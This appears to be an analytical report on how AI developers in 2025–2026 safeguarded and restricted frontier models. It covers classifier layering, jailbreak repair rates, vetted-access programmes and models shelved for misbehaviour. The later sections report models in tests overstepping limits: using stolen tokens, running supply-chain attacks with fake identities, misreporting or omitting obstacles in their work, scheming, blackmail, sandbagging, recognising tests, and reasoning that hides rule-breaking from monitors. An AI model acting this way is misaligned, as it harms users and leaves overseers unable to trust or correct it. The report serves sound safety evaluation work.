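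Safeguards often have the same blind spots, especially if one company trained them all on similar examples. Assuming that they fail independently can therefore make layering look more effective than it is. An example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reaches a failure probability of one in ten billion under that assumption.

Suppose that 90% of attacks are ordinary and each layer misses 5% of them. The other 10% take an unusual form, and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%), but the layers' combined miss rate is very different.

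| Number of layers | Attacks missed if failures are independent | Attacks missed with a shared weakness | Attacks missed if the attacker always uses the unusual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 17% |

With three layers, the shared weakness makes the system miss about 17 times as many attacks as the simple calculation predicts. The last column matters most because attackers will learn to use the unusual form every time, and they will then succeed about one time in six.

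The remedy is to choose layers that make different mistakes and measure whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on real jailbreak attempts and found that two separate classifiers gave more similar scores than the probe and a separate classifier did. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for the same reason, although both could still miss anything left out of the policy behind them.

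Buying a second classifier from another company may add little protection, because it may miss the same attacks as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have found correlated errors among language models from different vendors. A tester can check for this by collecting the attacks that got past the first classifier and measuring what share the second one stops. That share can be much lower than the share it stops of attacks in general.

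### Why most flags fall on legitimate users

Very few people ask an AI model for help with a weapon. Even an accurate classifier will therefore flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose a company handles 100 million exchanges a day and its classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured, for a total of 50,000 flags. If one exchange in a million is a real attempt at serious misuse, a classifier that catches 95% of attempts will find 95 of the 100. The other 49,905 flags, or 99.8% of the total, are for exchanges with legitimate users.

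If real attempts were a hundred times as common, the classifier would catch 9,500 of them, but 81% of the flags would still be mistakes.

The classifier can still be useful, because blocking 50,000 answers may be acceptable if it stops 95 dangerous ones. But banning someone after one flag would be unfair. A company should use a flag to trigger a closer check, as OpenAI's two-stage monitor does, and look for a pattern before acting against the account.

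Even repeated flags can come from a legitimate user, because a virologist or a security researcher asks about sensitive subjects all day. If flags fell at random on 0.05% of a legitimate user's exchanges, the chance of three or more in 40 exchanges would be about one in a million, but for these users the chance is much higher. In Anthropic's repair test, the classifier wrongly blocked about a fifth of advanced biology questions, which would barely change the false-positive rate over all traffic. Companies should publish false-positive rates for the most affected professions alongside the overall rate, and let those users apply for an exemption.

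### Deciding that the safeguards are good enough

Anthropic's standard required its safeguards to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company said it couldn't quantify this precisely, because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.

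It did offer one estimate that others can examine. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. How often that happens depends on two things:

Share of days with a working jailbreak ≈ days needed for a repair ÷ days between new jailbreaks

If a repair takes five days, the company can meet the one-in-ten figure only if new public jailbreaks appear at most once every 50 days. A one-in-five figure would allow one every 25 days. A company can check its estimate by tracking how long repairs take and how often new public jailbreaks appear.

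By this estimate, someone working on a weapon for 60 days would have a working jailbreak for 6 to 12 of them. The long gaps would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs advice every time something goes wrong, but much less of one for an attacker who could save up questions and ask them all on one of those days. Anthropic's experts thought the first kind of attacker more likely, and the company's argument for its safeguards depends heavily on their being right.

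OpenAI's published argument for Astra relies more on the test results and on the number of barriers an attacker would have to pass. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI had explained that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that the company places obstacles throughout the chain. The full case for Astra is in an internal report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership used when approving the release. OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers. It did not say what result would have shown the safeguards to be inadequate.

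A company can set passing marks for its protections without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Before testing starts, it could write down how many hours a skilled outside team must work without finding a universal jailbreak, how quickly the company must be able to fix one, and what share of harmless biology and security questions the protections must let through. If the system misses any of these marks, the company should delay the release.

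Anthropic promised to review its case for the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. It also promised to investigate and take any corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken that case. The 30-day rule matters more than the annual review because a working jailbreak may become public long before the next review is due.

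## Limiting who can use the model

If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to offer a model to everyone, it can choose who gets the model. In 2026, developers did this by giving the whole model only to selected partners, selling it in two versions, releasing it broadly with some functions locked, or holding back the general release.

### Selected partners only

Because Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at hacking, Anthropic offered it in April 2026 only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had comparable models. It chose organisations mainly by how many other people they could protect. A repair to an operating system, for example, helps everyone who installs the update.

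Google similarly limited access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, giving it first to members of the Fairwind Program, its limited-access scheme for cyber defenders. These members and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", quoted in BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google planned to use the early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards.

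Google has published its admission rules in some detail. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, gave priority to three groups: governments and their cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose technology many others depend on. The programme had more than 650 partners when it launched on 2 September. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists these conditions:

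- Google checks an applicant's security history and its record of ethical conduct.
- Only the partner's own cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the model, and the partner must track their use.
- Users must log in with a method that resists phishing.
- Partners may not share or resell access.
- Partners may use the model for work such as authorised attack simulations and malware analysis, but only for defence or academic research.

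The wider restriction on Argon lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, Engadget reported in *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The web title of Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described the model as available "for everyone", although users of the free Gemini service still couldn't get it. Vetted defenders kept a version with specialised cyber abilities, and Google said it would admit hundreds more partners, according to The News' *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

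This makes it a little easier to judge whether Argon's restricted launch was a safety escalation. After the defenders, Google gave access to paying customers first, an order it might also have chosen for commercial reasons. The separate cyber version is better evidence of a safety motive, because Google kept restricting it after the main model went on sale. But in his explanation, Kavukcuoglu doesn't say which test result, if any, made the phased release necessary.

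### Two versions of one model

In June 2026, Anthropic moved from a single restricted model to two versions of the same underlying model. It sells Claude Fable 5, with stricter safeguards, to general customers and Claude Mythos 5, with looser safeguards, to approved customers. The company has updated the two together, most recently releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Google had a similar pair of models before Argon. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* explains that Flash Cyber has more permissive cyber safeguards, so it is available only to trusted defenders who need the extra abilities. The ordinary version has safeguards against both cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

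Having two versions lets most customers use the model without waiting for the company to vet defenders, and gives defenders a version without the filters meant for unvetted users. But this depends on both the vetting and the safeguards on the general version. Someone who finds a reliable jailbreak for Fable may be able to do much of what Anthropic reserved for Mythos customers. The split also gives no extra protection against theft of the weights.

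### Broad release with some functions reserved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary users but limited its most advanced hacking functions. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the model met its Critical threshold and said that a small group of alpha testers would get those functions first. More defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of the company's Daybreak programme. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the testers or what applicants to Daybreak Blue would have to show.

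OpenAI's published hacking test results for Astra came from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access. An ordinary user should therefore get much less help with an attack than those scores suggest, if the safeguards work.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. They could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and those with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task running through the API, which businesses use to build their own products, simply stops.

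### Holding the general release

The hold that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 is the strictest limit on ordinary customers, who cannot use the affected models at all. The stated reason was that Anthropic's misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. In the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei didn't name the models or say what standard the classifiers must reach. He wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" paused the releases and pushed back some launches.

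The hold covers general release, so as worded it would still let Anthropic give the models to selected partners. Anthropic has not announced an end date. The January deadline in some news reports applies to the separate training delay. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the announcement, so the hold either began after that launch or applies only to other models.

| Form of restriction | Case | Who gets the restricted abilities | How the restriction ends |
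|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners only | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Organisations that build or maintain important software | Anthropic moved to two versions in June |
| Selected partners only | Argon, 30 September 2026 | Fairwind members and Google's own teams | Paying customers got the general version on 13 October; the cyber version remains restricted |
| Two versions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Approved Mythos customers | No announced end |
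| Reserved functions | Astra, September 2026 | Alpha testers, then users of Daybreak Blue | OpenAI plans to expand access gradually |
| General release held | New Anthropic models, announced 30 November 2026 | Not announced | When the misuse classifiers improve |

### The argument for a head start

The best argument for restricting a model with hacking skills is that defenders who get it first can use those skills to fix software flaws before attackers find them. Flynn calls this period of early access an "adaptation window".

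There is some evidence that defenders can use such a window well. Google says its researchers used Flash Cyber to find a critical flaw in under two hours, work that usually takes months. Flynn wrote that defenders using the model with CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, could produce verified fixes in minutes instead of weeks. During early testing, Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide that earlier models had missed. These accounts all come from Google, which has an interest in selling the tools.

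A flaw also remains dangerous until users install the fix, and hospitals often cannot update their systems quickly. Help Net Security noted that Google didn't say whether the hospital flaw had been fixed. Google had a good reason not to name the software before it was fixed. A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, and models can already write attacks for publicly known flaws.

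The benefit therefore depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly fixes reach users. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, the share they repair before attackers catch up is:

Share repaired in time = (head start − time for a fix to reach users) ÷ time needed to search all the software

Suppose it takes six months to search all the important software.

| Head start | Repaired in time if fixes take two months to reach users | Repaired in time if fixes take one month |
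|---|---|---|
| 13 days | None | None |
| 4 months | 33% | 50% |
| 7 months | 83% | 100% |

In this example, getting fixes to users a month sooner helps as much as restricting access for an extra month. A company that restricts a model should therefore also help its partners deliver and install updates, since finding flaws faster won't protect anyone whose software stays out of date.

Google's 13-day restriction, shown in the first row, was too short by itself for most repairs, but it gave Google time to adjust its safeguards before strangers could attack them. Google kept safeguards on the general version when it opened Argon to paying customers. The head start continues after a broad release for as long as those safeguards prevent attackers from using the model's full abilities.

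### How long before attackers catch up

Even perfect safeguards on one company's model can't preserve the head start indefinitely. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can remove these models' safeguards, and the developers can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

The best open-weight models are estimated to be about four months behind the best closed models overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Measured from when defenders first get access, their head start from Mythos Preview would have run out between August and November 2026, and their head start from Argon would run out between the end of January and the end of April 2027.

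According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading US developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so his estimate is also relevant to how far open-weight models lag. His range is longer than four months, but he gave it as a usual upper limit, so the typical lag could still be four months.

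These figures don't reliably predict when open-weight models will match a particular closed model. A lag estimate normally measures how long ago the best closed models had the scores that open-weight models have now. If open-weight developers train heavily for well-known benchmarks, the gap will look smaller than it would be in a real attack. An average lag is also a poor guide to how long rivals will need to match an unusually large advance. Mythos Preview may have been such an advance, and its rivals could need much longer than seven months to match it.

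Other errors go the opposite way. Attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos if their targets are poorly defended. They could also get a strong model sooner by stealing weights or jailbreaking a rival's product. Freedom Bunker reported that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers and potential attackers both had other advanced models to try during Anthropic's hold. Whether those models offered the same dangerous help depended on their safeguards.

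A company planning a restricted release could assume that open-weight models will catch up on cyber tasks in four months, the cautious end of the range. It should test each new open-weight model on the same hacking tasks it used for its own. If an open-weight model matches the restricted one, continued restriction mainly hurts defenders outside the programme, and the company should give them access.

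### Who gets the advantage

A programme like Fairwind gives a few companies and governments abilities that everyone else lacks. A small hospital or local water company may face the same attackers but have no security team to apply with. Applicants have to go through Google's cloud business, so the programme may also bring that business customers. Google's own teams also got the version of Argon without cyber guardrails.

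Google replies that it began with the organisations most important to society, and that better software from large technology companies protects millions of people who use it. Any Google Cloud customer can also use CodeMender with publicly available models. Google has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities in the United States.

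This answers part of the objection. Giving access to companies that maintain common software protects many outsiders, and vetting every small hospital would be hard. But CodeMender with a public model is not the same as the restricted model, and the clinics cannot reach everyone. Companies could do more by letting approved security firms scan software for organisations that can't qualify for access. Google's security company, Wiz, already does something similar, using Argon to scan critical public infrastructure for serious exposures and fixing them for free.

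Government access raises a different problem, because many governments attack foreign computer systems as well as defending their own. An agency could use the model to find a software flaw and keep it secret for later use. Google limits partners to defensive and academic work, but a company may struggle to enforce such a rule against a security agency. Requiring partners to report new flaws to the software's maker by a fixed deadline would at least make a violation clearer.

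OpenAI has acknowledged that its limits on Astra will hinder defenders outside its programme. The limits will prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replied that the same abilities, without suitable safeguards, could make attackers more effective. That is a good reason to restrict access at first, but it becomes weaker as the company learns whom it can trust and as attackers get other models.

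### Whether danger claims are marketing

Critics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, traces the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 in full, a model developed by a research team that Amodei led. The blog argues that all of Anthropic's warnings this year came around the time of a product launch or financing event, but says it cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

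The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events that autumn. The blog dates the launches and stock market steps to 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. Between Amodei's essays of 12 September and 30 November, 69 of the 80 days were within 11 days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

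Amodei himself provides better evidence that caution can help a company commercially. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, so that those companies will copy it. He says customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. If he is right, restricting a dangerous model improves Anthropic's reputation as well as reducing risk. A company can have both motives, so evidence that it benefited from a warning doesn't show that the warning was false.

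A more useful test is whether outsiders can confirm the ability. Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during its benchmark test, and OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once maintainers have repaired such flaws, they can say how serious the flaws were and whether the company's account was accurate. Outside confirmation is much harder for biological weapons, because publishing the evidence could be dangerous.

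### When vetting fails

Vetting can fail if a company admits the wrong organisation or if someone misuses an approved organisation's account. The blog Tech Trenches reports, second-hand, that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The blog doesn't say what the group did with the model.

Even careful vetting becomes harder as a programme grows. For example, each partner might have a 0.1% chance a month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others.

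| Number of partners | Chance of at least one failure in a month | Chance over four months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 18% |
| 650 | 48% | 93% |

A programme the size of Fairwind should therefore assume that someone will gain unauthorised access, even if almost all its partners are careful. Google's rules on phishing-resistant logins and tracking employees' use make this less likely and easier to trace.

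A stolen account is usually easier to contain than stolen weights. The company can close the account, examine what the intruder asked and warn the makers of any software involved. The intruder can do more harm the longer the company takes to notice, so the company should keep monitoring its trusted users for unusual activity even after it removes the filters that block their work.

This also affects whom a company should admit first. Admitting the hundredth maintainer of widely used software may protect many people, while admitting another large customer with no special role creates a similar risk for less benefit. Google's plan to admit hundreds more partners is easier to justify if Google ranks them by how much protection they can provide rather than how much they spend.

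### What the companies have given up

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In his November essay, he wrote more generally that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Neither statement includes a dollar amount.

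The claim is plausible, because a company that withholds its best model from most customers loses some sales and gives rivals time to catch up. But the loss was smaller than four months of all possible sales, because selected partners used the model for part of that time and Anthropic could still sell its older models to everyone else. The restricted launch may also have attracted customers who would otherwise have chosen a competitor.

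*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in the newsletter thezvi, does not fully accept Amodei's account of Anthropic's record. It argues that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. Anthropic could support Amodei's account by publishing the date when the model was ready to sell, the orders it turned down and the safety work it completed before release.

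The stock market's reaction to the November announcements doesn't show how much investors expected the delays to cost. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened. Investors might have expected the delays to cost little, or even to help, but the rise could also reflect buying by index funds. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them whatever they thought of the hold.

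## Restricting a model because it misbehaves in tests

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. A company may also hold a model back because of what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, such as using a password without permission or claiming to have finished work that it skipped. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over this kind of behaviour.

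To measure how prone a model is to misbehave, testers give it a task and a chance to break a rule, then count how often it does. That rate can change a lot when the test conditions change.

### Ability, tendency and containment

How much harm a misbehaving model does depends on how often it tries something unauthorised, how often the attempt would work, and how often the company's controls miss it:

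Harmful actions = tasks × share with an attempt × share that would succeed × share that controls miss

The table uses invented numbers for two models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tries something unauthorised | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks |
| Would succeed if nothing stopped it | 5% | 50% |
| Controls miss the attempt | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful actions per million tasks | 5 | 50 |

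The newer model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much harm.

GPT-6 Astra changed in the same directions. To estimate how likely it was to misbehave, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming tool, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next step. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

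Astra's ability rose much more sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This shows that an unauthorised attack by Astra would be more dangerous than one by Sol. It doesn't show that Astra or its successor could break into any well-defended company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

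OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less warning than Sol's did. Halving the number of flags was an improvement, but it could not by itself show that the overall risk had fallen.

### How the frameworks treat misbehaviour

OpenAI requires protection against a model's own unauthorised actions once the model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. It reasons that such a model could cause severe harm even without a malicious user, during development and after release. It therefore trains the model to stay within its limits and monitors it for unauthorised actions. Since Astra, OpenAI has also required models of this class to pass alignment tests before staff can use them as coding agents, and then to go through a period of restricted use.

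In this system, a company must strengthen a model's safeguards because of what it finds the model can do, and tests of how the model behaves help show whether the company has met that requirement. If a Critical model misbehaves in tests, its safeguards have fallen short, much as they would have if its classifiers were easy to jailbreak.

For its sabotage threshold, Anthropic relies mainly on monitoring and a risk report, in which it assesses the risk based on the model's behaviour, its opportunities to do harm and the controls around it. In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not negligible. This approach takes account of all the evidence but doesn't set a rate of misbehaviour at which Anthropic would have to withhold a model.

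Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches Level 1 if it understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that, without further protections, Google cannot rule out that it would undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 if Google cannot rule this out even when an automated system monitors its written reasoning. Google proposed such monitoring as the response to Level 1 and was still researching a response to Level 2.

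Google's levels measure the ability to escape control, so a model could reach them without ever trying to escape. The advantage is that the company doesn't have to trust that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. However, the levels wouldn't catch a careless model that regularly exceeds its instructions and doesn't try to hide it.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

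In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived very often when deception helped it reach a goal, and therefore advised Anthropic not to deploy that version either publicly or internally.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, along with its own explanation. The early snapshot followed harmful instructions too readily when they appeared in the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model. Many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, and Anthropic thought the model was largely following that instruction. The company put later versions through several more rounds of training to correct this. After similar tests on the final model, Anthropic was confident that the high rates of deception were gone.

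The explanation is plausible, but extreme obedience is also dangerous in a product whose customers write their own system prompts. Apollo's advice applied only to the snapshot it had tested, and Anthropic relied on its own tests to show that the final model was better. A company in this position should ask the outside testers to repeat their tests on the version it plans to release.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of weapons risks, not because the model misbehaved in tests. The final model still attempted blackmail in some contrived test scenarios, and Anthropic released it anyway.

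### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, for long tasks with little human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

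Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 was not the model that had got around an internet restriction during training on 20 September.

Jain described a trade-off in GPT-6.1, which had improved on "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A more persistent model finishes more work but is also more likely to look for a way around a deliberate obstacle. OpenAI had seen the same problem in GPT-6 Astra, and attributed most of the misbehaviour in programming tasks to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden was allowed.

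OpenAI accepted a commercial cost by cancelling the launch on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic released a new model. But the cost may have been modest. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, noted in September that GPT-6.1 already existed and that most of its training could be done within a week. OpenAI also planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later GPT-6 releases, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

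In the quoted remarks, Jain gave no test scores and didn't say how high the standard was, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 narrowly missed a fixed standard or OpenAI's leaders looked at mixed results and decided against it.

A later claim that GPT-6.1 went to limited access in October remains unconfirmed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published on 17 November, still described the update as scrapped and did not mention a limited release.

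GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released that day, gives some idea of what the company would accept. It and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls "blocker deception". So at least one of the problems that stopped GPT-6.1, inaccurate reporting, was still present to some degree in its replacement.

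OpenAI may therefore be using the behaviour of the model already on sale as a rough standard. The newsletter objected that equal scores mean the company is falling behind, because each new model faces harder situations and its test results are less reliable. The formula above raises a similar worry, since a more capable model is more dangerous if it is just as prone to misbehave.

### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra, with opposite results

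Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and added a trap, called a honeypot, to the systems around each one. A model could break into a neighbouring service and steal the answer instead of solving the problem.

Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in about half the tests. OpenAI reported the figure as 56% on 1 September, 55.4% in the system card and 48% on its launch page. Astra made no such attacks and solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

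AISI's result, published on 28 September, suggested the opposite. It tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people will install. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what it would attempt when nothing intervened, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

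| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest ExploitGym problems | Difficult hacking exercises |
| Forbidden target | Planted services beside the assigned one | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| Environment | A simulated version of the benchmark | A scenario simulated entirely by language models |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 29.2% |
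| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |

Both sets of results can be accurate. OpenAI built the honeypot after the Hugging Face break-in and says it did not train Astra on similar traps, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Astra may have learned to leave a test's own equipment alone without learning to do the same with other people's software. The forbidden actions also differed. Attacking the honeypot required a technical break-in, while in AISI's scenario the model had time to build trust with developers before submitting malicious code.

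In another AISI test, described in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Sol broke the rules of hacking exercises in 12.6% of runs. Its rate of misbehaviour was about 6%, 13% or 55%, depending on the test, so a company that quotes only one of these figures can make the model look much better or worse.

The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. In an earlier round reported in Astra's system card, AISI did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI made the limits more explicit, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). Customers can substantially reduce the risk by listing what an agent may access, but at a rate of 0.4%, a company running 1,000 comparable tasks a day would still see about four attacks a day if nothing else stopped them.

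Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission before acting. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. The reply was arguably ambiguous, but in some runs Astra noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated, so it went ahead without believing that a person had agreed.

OpenAI's other tests mostly favoured Astra. Sol tried to get around a refusal by Codex's automatic safety reviewer in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. When a warning or an access error blocked a task, Sol looked for another way to finish it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work, unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI built the safety-reviewer and warning tests after Astra's training had ended, so it could not have trained on them.

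The results support OpenAI's claim that Astra follows explicit restrictions better than Sol. They don't support a general claim that it stays within its authorised scope, because AISI found a situation in which it did worse than Sol. A company using Astra for security work should state the limits explicitly and block its access to everything outside them.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it works out that it is in a test. Suppose that it recognises some runs as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them:

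Measured rate = share of runs it takes to be real × its rate of misbehaviour in those runs

Apollo's results for Astra show how much recognising tests could matter. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. If Astra recognised half the runs as tests and falsified nothing in them, its rate in the others would be 0.34%, which is still low. If it recognised 99% of them, the rate in the rest would be 17%.

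In its written reasoning, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Nobody knows how often it actually recognised a test, and these figures are better read as minimums, because a model can do so without writing it down. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

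OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness in its replay of Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, though the correction misses any awareness the models did not express.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, raised a related objection about the honeypot test. Sol nearly always reasoned about how testers would judge it, so some of its good behaviour may have been meant to impress them. Readers need to compare how often the two models reasoned this way to judge whether Astra was different, but the post found such comparisons for only three tests.

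Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacked only when it correctly judged its surroundings to be fake, the 29.2% figure would overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI calls this possibility the main limitation of its results.

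However, a model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. According to Astra's system card, other companies' models had stated in earlier incidents that parts of a real environment were simulated, and then acted outside their limits. Real events also make misbehaviour in simulations harder to dismiss. AISI identified 19 cases of unauthorised activity in an exercise with a live internet connection. Two involved Sol, as OpenAI acknowledged.

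### When the written reasoning misleads

If a model's chain of thought is incomplete, testers can misjudge whether it broke a rule deliberately and whether it suspected a test.

To measure this, OpenAI had another model read Astra's notes and answer questions about what Astra had done. That model did worse than it had with Sol's notes, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. Astra also used milder wording in some impossible programming tasks, describing a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, where Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the rule. A monitor looking for an admission would be more likely to miss Astra's workaround, though OpenAI noted that the wording wasn't necessarily an attempt to hide anything.

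Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's when the reader saw only the actions. That helps the reader spot obvious harm, such as deleting files, but it helps much less when a model does poor work on purpose, because deliberate failure and an honest mistake can look identical.

Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety-related tasks it disliked, according to the news site Transformer. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research in a simulated AI company and found none. This is reassuring about open sabotage, but a test that relies on spotting bad work can't rule out sabotage that testers would mistake for an error.

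OpenAI said it would not let monitorability fall further beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. Ten weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

### Setting a bar for behaviour

A company can make these tests more informative by changing one thing at a time. In November 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers separate tests that observe behaviour from tests that show what causes it, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. AISI ran a causal test when it changed the instructions. Apollo ran another when it told Astra how false data would cause harm, and the falsified labels disappeared in all 20,000 runs.

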